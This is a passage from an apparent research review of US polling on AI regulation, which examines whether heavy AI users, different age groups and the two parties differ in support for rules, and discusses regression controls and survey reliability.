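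Its published result on regulation comes from a question about whose judgment people would trust more on regulating AI, the chief executive of an AI company or their member of Congress. Among all adults, 26% chose the chief executive, 34% chose their member of Congress and 40% were unsure. Among heavy users, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. Heavy users were therefore as likely as the public to choose Congress, but fewer were unsure and more chose the chief executive.

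Voters who trust a chief executive's judgment do not necessarily want fewer rules. Navigator Research notes that many AI leaders called in September 2026 for the technology to advance more slowly, so a voter who trusts them might want strict regulation. But the result is relevant to the worry about slow harms. If heavy users want regulation and would like AI companies to shape it, they may accept weaker rules than other people would, and asking how much regulation they want would not reveal this.

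The Washington AI Network also looked at a narrower group than Annenberg or Navigator did, and those pollsters' broader categories could hide a large difference among the heaviest users. Suppose that 18% of Annenberg's spring respondents used AI several times a day, which would be nearly half of its heavy users. If the other heavy users answered as light users did, with 70% saying "too little", then only about 49% of the heaviest users said so. The same calculation for the summer gives about 57%. Annenberg's figures are therefore compatible with a gap of 13 to 21 points between the heaviest users and light users, but they don't show that there is one.

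Insincere answers could have exaggerated the 20-to-40-point differences but probably didn't create all of them. Morning Consult conducted the poll online, and the 18% who said they use AI several times a day are only about 270 people. Pew estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in samples were bogus, meaning that they answered insincerely and tended to say yes. That would be 60 to 105 people in a poll of this size. If all of them claimed to use AI several times a day, they would make up between 22% and 39% of the heavy users. Even in the worst case, about 45% of the genuine heavy users would have supported a local data centre, still well above the 34% for all adults.

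Annenberg also asked about data centres and found almost no such divide. In its summer survey, 17% of heavy users supported building new ones in their area and 60% were opposed, compared with 11% and 64% of non-users. If two thirds of people who use AI several times a day supported them, and those people made up about half of Annenberg's heavy users, support among heavy users should have been at least 33%. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 23% of heavy users chose, but most of them would have to lean towards support for the two polls to agree. The difference is therefore probably due partly to the samples as well as the wording.

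### Comparisons that nobody has published

Several of the largest surveys ask about both AI use and regulation but don't break down support for regulation by use. Vigers and Lall report users' trust in AI, but report support for safety rules only for the public as a whole and by party. Rutgers found that 59% of Americans want AI strictly regulated, 25% favour minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 27% use AI every day, but doesn't report daily users' views on regulation separately. Pew's 2025 study compares experts with the public, but not users with non-users.

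In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit, while 67% had not too much or none. The published totals combine all adults, and a breakdown by chatbot use would measure trust in the government, not support for regulation.

Pew is well placed to settle the size of the gap between users and non-users. It questioned 5,119 adults in that survey, of whom about a quarter used chatbots daily and about half didn't use them at all. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between daily users and non-users would be about 3 points before weighting and perhaps 4 or 5 after it, roughly half of Annenberg's. That would be small enough to clearly distinguish a gap of 8 points from no gap.

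## Does the gap survive when other differences are held constant?

People who use AI a lot may also be younger, better educated or more likely to work at a desk than people who don't, and any of these differences could account for the gap of 7 to 10 points that Annenberg found. Part of the gap probably remains when researchers control for such differences. But only a few studies have tried to, and most of them either measured something other than personal use of AI or asked about something other than regulation.

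The usual tool is regression. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation such as

support for regulation = a + b × AI use + c × age + d × education

and a computer picks the numbers a, b, c and d that bring the predictions as close as possible to people's actual answers. The number b, called the coefficient on AI use, is the difference in support that goes with one more step of use among people of the same age and education. Age and education are the controls.

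If graduates use AI more and, for unrelated reasons, also want more regulation, a simple comparison of users and non-users would understate any opposition associated with use. Controlling for education, the confounder here, fixes this problem. But a regression can only control for traits that the survey measured, and it usually assumes that a trait such as age shifts support by the same amount among users and non-users.

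### Why controlling for trust can hide an effect

Controls can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose a town has 50 AI users and 50 non-users, and support for more regulation there depends only on whether people trust AI.

| | Users wanting more regulation | Non-users wanting more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust AI | 16 of 40 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| People who don't trust AI | 7 of 10 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
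| Everyone | 23 of 50 (46%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

Overall, support for regulation differs by 18 points between AI users and non-users. There is no gap among people who trust AI or among people who don't, so a regression that controls for trust would give AI use a coefficient of zero.

The figures in the table can't show whether trust in AI came before use or after it, and the answer determines whether zero is correct. If the people who took up AI already trusted it, using it changed nobody's mind about regulation, and zero is correct. If using AI made people trust it, and that trust made them want fewer rules, then use lowered support by as much as 18 points, an effect that the regression result doesn't show.

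Perceived risk raises the same problem. Using AI can make people see less risk in it, through learning or wishful thinking, and a regression that holds perceived risk constant leaves out both changes. It could still pick up an effect among users whose beliefs about AI stay the same but who would hate to be without it. Controlling for trust and perceived risk therefore tests only whether use is associated with less support for regulation for reasons other than those beliefs.

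### Exposure to AI and support for slowing it down

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of controls can matter. It uses answers from 1,099 American adults who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey online between May and July 2023. It examines two outcomes, each scored from 1 to 7. The first is support for slowing AI development, averaged over three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. The second is support for bans on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

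Their measure of exposure averages how often people had contact with AI systems and how often they came across news or stories about AI, each rated from 0 for "never" to 5 for "daily". It is therefore not a measure of use. Someone who read about AI every day but never had contact with an AI system would score 2.5, well above the sample's average of 1.38.

The coefficients below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. A coefficient of −0.16 means people whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were 0.16 standard deviations less supportive.

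| What Bullock and colleagues held constant | Exposure and support for slowing AI | Exposure and support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Age, gender, income, education, race and politics | −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| The same, plus trust in government, AI companies and AI systems | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.09 |

Personal background and politics thus explain about a quarter of the link between exposure and opposition to slowing AI, and about half of the weaker link with opposition to bans. The remaining link with opposition to slowing AI is modest. If the relationship is linear, a person with daily exposure would score about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale than an otherwise similar person with none. That would put the average person with daily exposure at about 4.1, still slightly in favor of slowing AI down.

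The negative link (−0.16) disappears once the regression includes trust (+0.04). People with more exposure to AI tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.49), and people who trusted it were less keen to slow it down or ban parts of it. The −0.16 figure is the better guide to the effect of exposure if contact with AI builds trust, and +0.04 is better if trusting people seek AI out. Both processes probably occur, and Bullock and colleagues say they cannot test causation with their data.

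A final version of the regression adds perceived risk, including whether people think AI is likely to cause human extinction. For bans, the coefficient on exposure falls to 0.01. For slowing AI, the published coefficient is almost certainly a copying error. It is +0.16, which would mean that exposed people are clearly more supportive, but it and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government in the same column. A second version of this regression, which measures trust in government with a single question, gives −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

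This survey shows little sign that people with more exposure to AI wanted less restriction for reasons unrelated to trust or risk. That is weak evidence against the idea that people come to oppose rules simply because they would hate to lose the technology. It is weak because few people could have depended on a chatbot by mid-2023, and reading news about AI doesn't make anyone dependent on it.

### Knowing about AI is not the same as using it

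In the largest of these studies, people more familiar with AI were more supportive of regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that "AI requires regulation" was 5.28. People with high knowledge of AI scored 0.26 points higher than others (margin of error about 0.09), after controls for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, perceived risk, and trust in government and technology firms.

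High knowledge meant answering three factual questions correctly: identifying face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. About 23% of respondents did. The regression doesn't include how often people used AI, which can easily differ from how much they know about it. For example, a student may use ChatGPT every day without having heard of Anthropic.

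Controlling for perceived risk makes even the effect of knowledge hard to interpret. The full difference is larger than 0.26 if learning about AI makes people see more risk in it, and smaller if learning about it reassures them.

Careless answering could also produce a link like this one. People who click at random will rarely get three quiz questions right, and their answers will average 4 on the regulation scale, well below everyone else's. If about a fifth of the low-knowledge group answered that way, random clicking would explain the whole 0.26-point difference. That share is high, but 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg got much the same results from attentive respondents in their main experiment, but that experiment tested which kinds of regulation people prefer, not whether they want any.

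In the experiment, people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Those with high knowledge had a stronger preference than others for rules made by governments over rules made by technology firms, but the two groups preferred safety to innovation about equally. In the Washington AI Network's poll, by contrast, the heaviest users were unusually willing to trust an AI company's chief executive on regulation. Knowledge and heavy use may well have different effects on who people think should write the rules.

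A German survey has the same limitation, because its interviewers did not ask how often people used AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with a probability sample of 1,506 people. The interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether people were interested in AI, felt informed about it, had discussed it with friends or had searched for information about it.

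Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network rather than a regression. The network maps which answers help predict which others once the rest are known. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leaning and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate. Interest and searching for information mainly predicted whether people had heard of those rules. But the researchers ruled out in advance any link from opinions about AI to exposure, so the network cannot show whether people's views led them to seek out AI.

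### Optimism and worry among users

The clearest result about personal use comes from a British survey that didn't ask about regulation. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults through Prolific in December 2025. Respondents rated chatbots on a scale from 0 (they will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (they will create more benefits than harms). People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher than everyone else, after controls for age, gender, education and political orientation. By comparison, the gap between men and women was about 7 points.

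Weekly users also worried less about the risks of chatbots. Their odds of agreeing that they were worried were 0.35 times those of other people. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't. About 70% of the whole sample was worried, so an odds ratio of 0.35 means that roughly 63% of weekly users were worried, compared with 83% of the rest. Weekly users' odds of trusting what chatbots told them were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic.

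Users' more favourable attitudes therefore aren't due only to their age, gender, education or politics. This makes the choice of controls in the American survey more important. Use and trust are so closely correlated that a regression holding trust constant relies heavily on unusual people, such as frequent users who distrust chatbots and non-users who trust them.

The British sample was probably keener on technology than the country as a whole. About 68% of it used chatbots weekly, whereas Enock and Margetts cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC that put the national figure at 35%. Only about 7% had never used a chatbot or weren't sure whether they had, so the comparison is mostly between weekly and occasional users. A majority of weekly users were still worried, so many of them could still want regulation.

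Heavy users seemed more concerned in one respect in an older American survey, Wave 119 of Pew's American Trends Panel, from December 2022. Pew asked respondents whether AI would have a major impact over the next 20 years on workers generally and on them personally. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) reanalysed the answers of about 5,145 workers, reweighting the lighter users to match heavy users in age, income, education, industry and other traits.

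| Workers' view of AI's impact on workers generally | Lighter users expecting a major impact on themselves | Heavy users expecting a major impact on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Not a major impact | 9% | 9% |
| A major impact | 49% | 59% |

Ford concludes that experience with AI makes a distant threat feel personal. If so, using AI could increase support for regulation among people who fear for their jobs, which is the opposite of what people worried about dependence expect. But Ford treats these workers' answers as concern, although Pew asked them about a major impact, which could be a welcome one, so a programmer who expected AI to double her output would count as concerned.

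The age of the data matters more. Heavy users were the 35% of workers who said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT had been public for only about two weeks at the time of the survey, so nearly all of them must have had other products in mind, and many people don't recognise AI in those products. Ford also acknowledges that heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI, and that people may use AI more because they already connect it with their own work.

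### Managers who are worried and still oppose rules

Companies can be concerned about AI and still oppose regulating it. In a survey of managers in Danish firms, reported in *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely both to express concern about it and to oppose regulating it. Across the whole sample, however, firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulation. The researchers also gave some managers information about AI's economic consequences and regulation, which partly increased the concern they expressed but did not significantly change the policies they preferred.

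This is the closest match to the worry about dependence in any of these studies, but managers are in a different position from the public. Rules on AI would take time and money from their firms, while many of the benefits would go to customers, job applicants and other outsiders. A manager may also worry that competitors will use AI better, which regulation would not fix. The survey measured the firm's experience with AI, so a manager who never uses a chatbot could count as highly experienced. An employee in the same firm might use AI all day and still want strict rules on how her manager uses it to assess her.

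The Danish result may be better evidence about lobbying than about voters. If firms oppose regulation more as they come to rely on AI, politicians could face growing pressure not to regulate, even while public support holds steady.

### Do users oppose bans more than ordinary rules?

People who use AI might oppose bans more than other rules, because a ban could take away a tool they like, while a testing requirement or a privacy rule would usually leave it in place. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 American adults through Prolific about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. In exploratory regressions that also included age, gender, political views and religiosity, people who reported using generative AI more were more opposed to governments banning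 or discouraging such systems. They mention no similar link between use and opposition to regulating such systems now, and 66% of the public supported regulating them now.

That contrast is only weak evidence. Each person saw a random half of the statements, so only about 360 or 370 people answered each one, and a weak link between use and views on regulation could have gone unnoticed. The question was also about a kind of AI that most respondents thought unlikely to exist yet. Someone might oppose a ban because they are curious about the technology, and a chatbot user would not obviously lose anything if it were banned.

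The AIMS survey points the other way, since exposure was linked more strongly to opposition to slowing AI than to opposition to bans. The same people answered both sets of questions, so the comparison is fairly precise and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the format of the questions might explain it. Agreeing with any of the three statements about bans counted as support, while agreeing with one of the three statements about slowing AI counted as opposition. A careless respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 7 on bans and 5 on slowing AI. If such respondents also claimed daily exposure, they would make exposed people seem less opposed to bans than they really are.

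| Study | What it measured about people's involvement with AI | What they were asked about | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Contact with AI and news about it | Slowing AI development | Less support |
| Bullock and colleagues | Contact with AI and news about it | Banning advanced AI | No clear link |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Self-rated use of generative AI | Banning or discouraging AI with experiences of its own | Less support |
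| Lundgren and Tallberg | Factual knowledge | Whether AI requires regulation | More support |
| *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* | The firm's experience with AI | Regulating AI | Less support |

Among the general public, involvement with AI was associated with opposition only when the question was about stopping, discouraging or slowing the technology. When the question was whether AI needs regulation, involvement was associated with support. But the first kind of question was paired with measures of exposure or use, and the second with knowledge, so either the question or the measure could explain the difference. The Hudson Pacific–Logit poll is also some evidence against the idea that users object to slowing AI down. Its question mentioned slower development, and users and non-users still gave similar answers, though the comparison had no controls.

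None of these studies reports a coefficient relating how often members of the public use AI to their support for ordinary rules such as safety testing. Annenberg's polls compare heavy and light users' answers to a general question about regulation, but without controlling for other differences between them. If controls shrank the gap by a quarter, as they did for support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey, the spring difference between heavy and light users would fall from 10 points to between 7 and 8, close to the smallest gap that a poll of that size can reliably detect.

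## How do age and party change the picture?

Age and party explain very little of the gap in views on regulation between heavy AI users and everyone else in Annenberg's polls. Each could account for about 1 of the gap's 7 to 9 points. To create such a gap, a trait has to be related to both AI use and views on regulation. Party is related to views on regulation but hardly at all to use. Age is related to use, but the age groups that use AI more don't consistently want less regulation.

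### The age group that uses AI most

If using AI makes people want less regulation, the age groups that use it most should want less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published AI use and support for regulation by age group for each of its 2026 surveys.

| Age | Heavy users, spring | "Too little" regulation, spring | Heavy users, summer | "Too little" regulation, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 43% | 70% | 37% | 74% |
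| 30 to 49 | 46% | 57% | 46% | 64% |
| 50 to 64 | 32% | 65% | 29% | 67% |
| 65 and over | 31% | 73% | 21% | 70% |

People aged 30 to 49 fit the prediction, since they use AI most and are the least likely to say the government has done too little. Adults under 30 don't fit it, because they use AI more than people over 50 but were the most likely to say "too little" in the summer. The 10-point gap between the two youngest groups is only just larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. The 16-point gap in the spring between people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over is more reliable.

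But age groups don't differ enough in their use of AI to make this a good test. In the summer, heavy users were 7 points less likely than everyone else to say "too little", and heavy use was 25 points more common among people aged 30 to 49 than among those 65 and over. If AI use were the only difference between these two age groups, their support should differ by a quarter of 7 points, or about 2 points, which no poll of this size could detect. The actual difference was 6 points. In the spring, the same calculation gives just over 1 point, but the actual difference was 16. So something other than AI use must be making people in their thirties and forties less keen on regulation.

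We can estimate how much of the use gap comes from age by assuming that 20% of adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are older. These shares are roughly right for the United States and reproduce Annenberg's overall figures. If people's views depended only on their age, heavy users would be about 1 point less likely than others to say "too little" in both surveys.

Averages for whole age groups can still hide differences within them. Heavy users under 30 might want much less regulation than non-users of the same age, even though the group as a whole wants a lot of it. Annenberg reports its results by age and by use, but not by both at once.

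Expectations about AI don't explain the age pattern either. In the spring, people who expected AI to harm the country were far more likely than optimists to say "too little". If that link had been the same at every age, about 67% of people aged 30 to 49 and 63% of those 65 and over would have said so, given how pessimistic each group was. The actual figures were 57% and 73%. People aged 30 to 49 were also the most worried about their own work, with 44% fearing they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 29% of adults under 30. It's not clear why they were still the most satisfied with what the government had done.

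### Young adults use AI and expect harm from it

In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, more than in any other age group, and 31% used them daily. Yet *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. The gap is partly because older people were more often unsure. Among those who had a view, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a negative effect.

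Adults under 30 are also the most likely to use AI in the ways that look most like dependence. One in five turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues don't report their views separately, and these users may well be more positive about AI than their peers. Still, adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group. Views on the pace of development barely differed by age, with 61% to 65% of each group saying AI was advancing too quickly, although daily use ranged from 7% among the oldest to 34% among people aged 30 to 49.

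Young adults' pessimism about AI is fairly new. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from a repeated survey with Bentley University, in which the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. That share was 10 points below the figure for all adults in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

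Young and old differ more over AI's effect on the environment than over jobs, however. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of people 65 and over, a 32-point gap. The gap was 19 points on jobs and 8 on privacy. A young person can find a chatbot useful every day and still object to its environmental impact.

### Why do some polls find that the young like AI more?

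Other pollsters have found the opposite. Data for Progress' *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*, published in 2023, reports that younger voters were more likely to feel excited or optimistic. James and Elbaum's *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?* cites an August 2025 Echelon Insights poll in which voters under 50 thought by 55% to 29% that AI would be helpful to humanity, while older voters were about evenly split. Russell and colleagues found in December 2025 that younger Americans generally viewed AI more positively, especially men under 55, 63% of whom were favourable.

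The date explains the 2023 result, because young adults in Gallup's polling were also less negative than the country as a whole that year. The other two results are harder to explain by date, because both polls are from 2025, when Gallup's young adults were already 5 points more negative than the public.

Another possible explanation is the definition of "young". Echelon's younger group runs up to 49 and Navigator's up to 54, so both include people in their thirties and forties, who are more positive about AI than people in their twenties. But this can't be the whole explanation either. In both Annenberg surveys, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 30 to 49 were each more likely to expect harm from AI than either of the two older groups, so the two younger groups combined would still be more pessimistic than the older groups combined.

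Wording probably matters more for Navigator's result than for Echelon's. Navigator asked whether people had a favourable view of AI, which a student might answer by thinking of the tool that helps with her essays, whereas Pew asked about society over 20 years. Echelon's question about humanity is close to Gallup's about harm and good, but Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of each, and about half of all adults did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to a question about people's day-to-day lives that had no such middle option. Generations hardly differed in that March 2026 poll, with 55% of Generation Z (people born between 1997 and 2008) and 58% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) expecting more harm than good.

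Sample type could also explain some of the difference between the polls. Navigator recruited volunteers online, and they may be unusually fond of technology. The three polls that found young people enthusiastic all surveyed voters, while Gallup, Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac surveyed adults in general. Young people who vote are probably better educated than those who don't, and both Navigator and Echelon found graduates more enthusiastic about AI. Young voters would therefore be more enthusiastic than young adults as a whole, but nobody has tested whether this effect is large enough to explain the difference.

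### Do the young want less regulation?

Most pollsters who ask about regulation itself find little difference between young and old. The table gives the share of each group that chose the answer in the second column.

| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, spring | Government has done "too little" | 70% (18 to 29) | 73% (65 and over) |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Government is not doing enough | 78% (born 1997 to 2008) | 74% (born 1946 to 1964) |
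| Annenberg, summer | Government has done "too little" | 74% (18 to 29) | 70% (65 and over) |

Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) similarly reports that 56% of people aged 18 to 29 and 58% of those 65 and over favoured regulating AI.

The exception is a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In that poll, 69% of voters under 30 thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. The gap was larger on whether regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, with 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group saying it should.

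Neither the date nor careless volunteers can explain this, because Fox conducted its poll between Annenberg's two surveys and drew its sample at random from a national voter file. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If about 150 of the voters were under 30 and 250 were 65 or over, the margin of error for a 15-point difference would be around 9 points before weighting. The second difference is even larger, at 22 points.

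Fox polled only registered voters, which might explain some of the gap but not all of it. If two thirds of adults under 30 are registered, the whole age group could match the 84% among older voters only if 114% of its unregistered members found regulation urgent, which is impossible.

The remaining explanation is that the polls asked different questions. Annenberg asked only whether more should have been done by now, whereas making people choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation measures their priorities. Someone who thinks the government has done too little about AI may still think housing is more urgent. So young adults are probably about as dissatisfied with current regulation as older ones, but give regulation less weight when it competes with something else. A politician who looked only at dissatisfaction would overestimate how many young voters would punish her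 for doing nothing.

### Age or generation?

Even if every poll agreed, a single survey could not show whether young and old people differ because of their ages or because of when they grew up. Everyone in a survey answers in the same year, so a person's age gives their year of birth to within a year. Quinnipiac sorts people by generation and Annenberg by age, but in 2026 Quinnipiac's Generation Z and Annenberg's adults under 30 were almost exactly the same part of the population.

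The two explanations lead to different forecasts. People aged 30 to 49 may be less keen on regulation because they are at a stage of life when they have busy jobs and AI saves them time. If so, they will want more regulation as they get older, and people now in their twenties will want less when they reach their forties. Or they may be less keen because they grew up when new technology seemed mostly welcome. In that case, they will keep that view as they age, and support among people over 65 will fall from the 2040s onwards.

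Repeating the survey for many years helps less than one might hope. Suppose that support changes steadily with all three quantities:

support = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year

A person's age plus their birth year always equals the survey year. In an equation that predicts support from all three, researchers can therefore add 1 to the coefficients on age and birth year, subtract 1 from the coefficient on survey year, and get the same prediction for every person in every year. A trend that looks like an effect of ageing under one set of coefficients may look like a change in the times under another, and no amount of survey data can show which is right. Researchers have to add an assumption from elsewhere, for instance that ageing by a few years makes no difference to support.

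Sudden changes are easier to interpret. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026. People aged 18 to 29 span 12 birth years, and over two years the two oldest leave the group while two new ones join. Even if nobody who left had held this view and everybody who joined did, the turnover would have added only about 17 points. Unless the samples were badly off, some people must have changed their minds, and they probably account for nearly all of the rise. Growing two years older is unlikely to turn people against AI, so the likeliest causes are things that happened during those two years.

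### Party goes with views but not with use

Party divides Americans on AI regulation much more than age does. In the Annenberg summer survey, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans. In the spring the figures were 77%, 61% and 53%.

Heavy users, however, are about equally common in both parties. In the summer, they made up 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans, so if people's views depended only on party, heavy users and everyone else would have given almost identical answers. In the spring, they made up 37% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans, a difference that could have produced about 1 point of a 9-point gap.

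A third of independents had not used AI in the past month, compared with about a fifth of each party. But the summer survey included only 157 independents, counting people who would not name a party.

Party differences could make the gap in support for regulation between AI users and non-users look smaller than it is within each party. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 41% of employed Democrats used AI for their jobs, compared with 33% of employed Republicans. If Democrats use AI more and also want more regulation, they raise the overall level of support among users. But the difference in use at work is small enough to be due to chance, and Annenberg found no similar difference in general use.

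Republicans differ from Democrats in much the same way that heavy users differ from other people. Republicans are far more likely to think the government has done about the right amount (31% against 12% in the summer), but hardly more likely to think it has done too much (9% against 8%).

### Judging the rules or judging the government

The difference between the parties depends heavily on how pollsters ask about regulation.

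| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: government is not doing enough | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| Annenberg, summer: government has done "too little" | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| McClain and colleagues: more concerned that government won't go far enough | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| Vigers and Lall: keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
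| Rutgers: regulate AI strictly | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| AI Policy Institute: require safety measures instead of having no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| Russell and colleagues: more regulation | 63% | 59% | 4 points |

The two largest differences between the parties come from questions about whether the government has done enough. Democrats' answers may partly reflect their general disapproval of the administration. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of President Trump's performance. When pollsters ask what the rules should be, the parties are within 10 points of each other, and in the Vanderbilt poll support was slightly higher among Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%).

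Pew's questions about trust support the same conclusion. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. Democrats evidently distrusted their own government rather than regulators in general.

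Severe measures divide the parties more. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The gap also depends on the rule's purpose. In an Ipsos poll, 67% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans wanted the federal government to make sure that AI outputs don't cause harm, but the parties were furthest apart on whether it should evaluate AI's effects on the environment.

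It is hard to tell whether the parties have moved closer together on the rules themselves. In July 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) asked people whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough. According to Governing, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats were more concerned that it would go too far. A year later, McClain and colleagues found the 9-point difference in the table. But the earlier question was about chatbots, and Pew asked it only of people who had heard of ChatGPT. Almost all of them picked a side, whereas 16% were unsure in 2024.

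### Republicans make an exception for AI

Republicans usually object to regulating business, so their support for regulating AI is unusual. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, allows a direct comparison. In November 2025, the group asked 2,257 likely voters first about AI and then about business in general.

| Which worries you more? | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
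|---|---|---|---|
| Government will not regulate AI enough | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| Government will regulate AI too much | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Government will not regulate business enough | 65% | 47% | 25% |
| Government will regulate business too much | 27% | 43% | 61% |

The parties are 40 points apart on whether the government will regulate business enough, but 9 points apart on whether it will regulate AI enough. At least 23% of Republicans must have worried about both too much regulation of business and too little regulation of AI, because the shares with each worry, 61% and 62%, add up to 123%.

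The published questionnaire lists "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business, so people who simply click the first answer would seem to make an exception for AI. But this would explain the result only if 37% of Republicans did so, compared with 6% of Democrats.

Distrust of technology companies probably helps explain the exception. In the same poll, 58% of Republicans did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority, and 74% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

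The usual party pattern can return when politicians take sides. When Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. Another question explained that Republicans wanted to put a ban on such state laws into the annual military funding bill and that Democrats opposed it. On that question, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided with the Democrats, widening the gap from 10 points to 33. The mention of the military bill may explain some of the change, but party labels alone often have this kind of effect.

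### The parties swapped places on confidence in AI

Between late 2024 and August 2026, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence in AI. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed. Rutgers used opt-in samples, but Pew Research Center found a similar but smaller shift in its probability samples. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

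From 2021 to 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop report that by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, because Republicans had become less concerned since 2023 and Democrats more concerned. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. However, people are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, and Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

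The swap more likely happened because people followed their parties, as the Trump administration began backing the AI industry, than because they grew more familiar with AI. Heavy use is about equally common in both parties, so if using AI generally built confidence in it, confidence should have risen in both.

Although Republicans are now the more confident party, 57% of them want AI strictly regulated, only 5 points fewer than Democrats. Rutgers' summary doesn't include 2024 party figures on strict regulation, so Republicans' new confidence may have reduced their support for it, but a clear majority still favors strict rules.

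## Did support for regulation fall as AI use spread?

Support for regulating AI rose while AI use grew quickly. Between 2023 and 2026, at least four American pollsters repeated a question about regulation, and all four found more support the second time. This counts against the idea that a country loses interest in regulating AI as it adopts the technology, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If new users become less supportive of regulation by about as much as the gap between users and non-users suggests, overall support would fall too little for most polls to detect.

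### How fast did use grow?

In the summer of 2024, Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one. Pew changed its question between the two surveys. The earlier one asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so it counted those who had tried ChatGPT once and stopped. Some of them may have answered no to the later question, in which case use rose by more than 16 points. For ChatGPT alone, Pew kept the same wording from 2023 to 2025, and use rose from 18% to 23% and then 34%. With the new wording, it was 44% in 2026.

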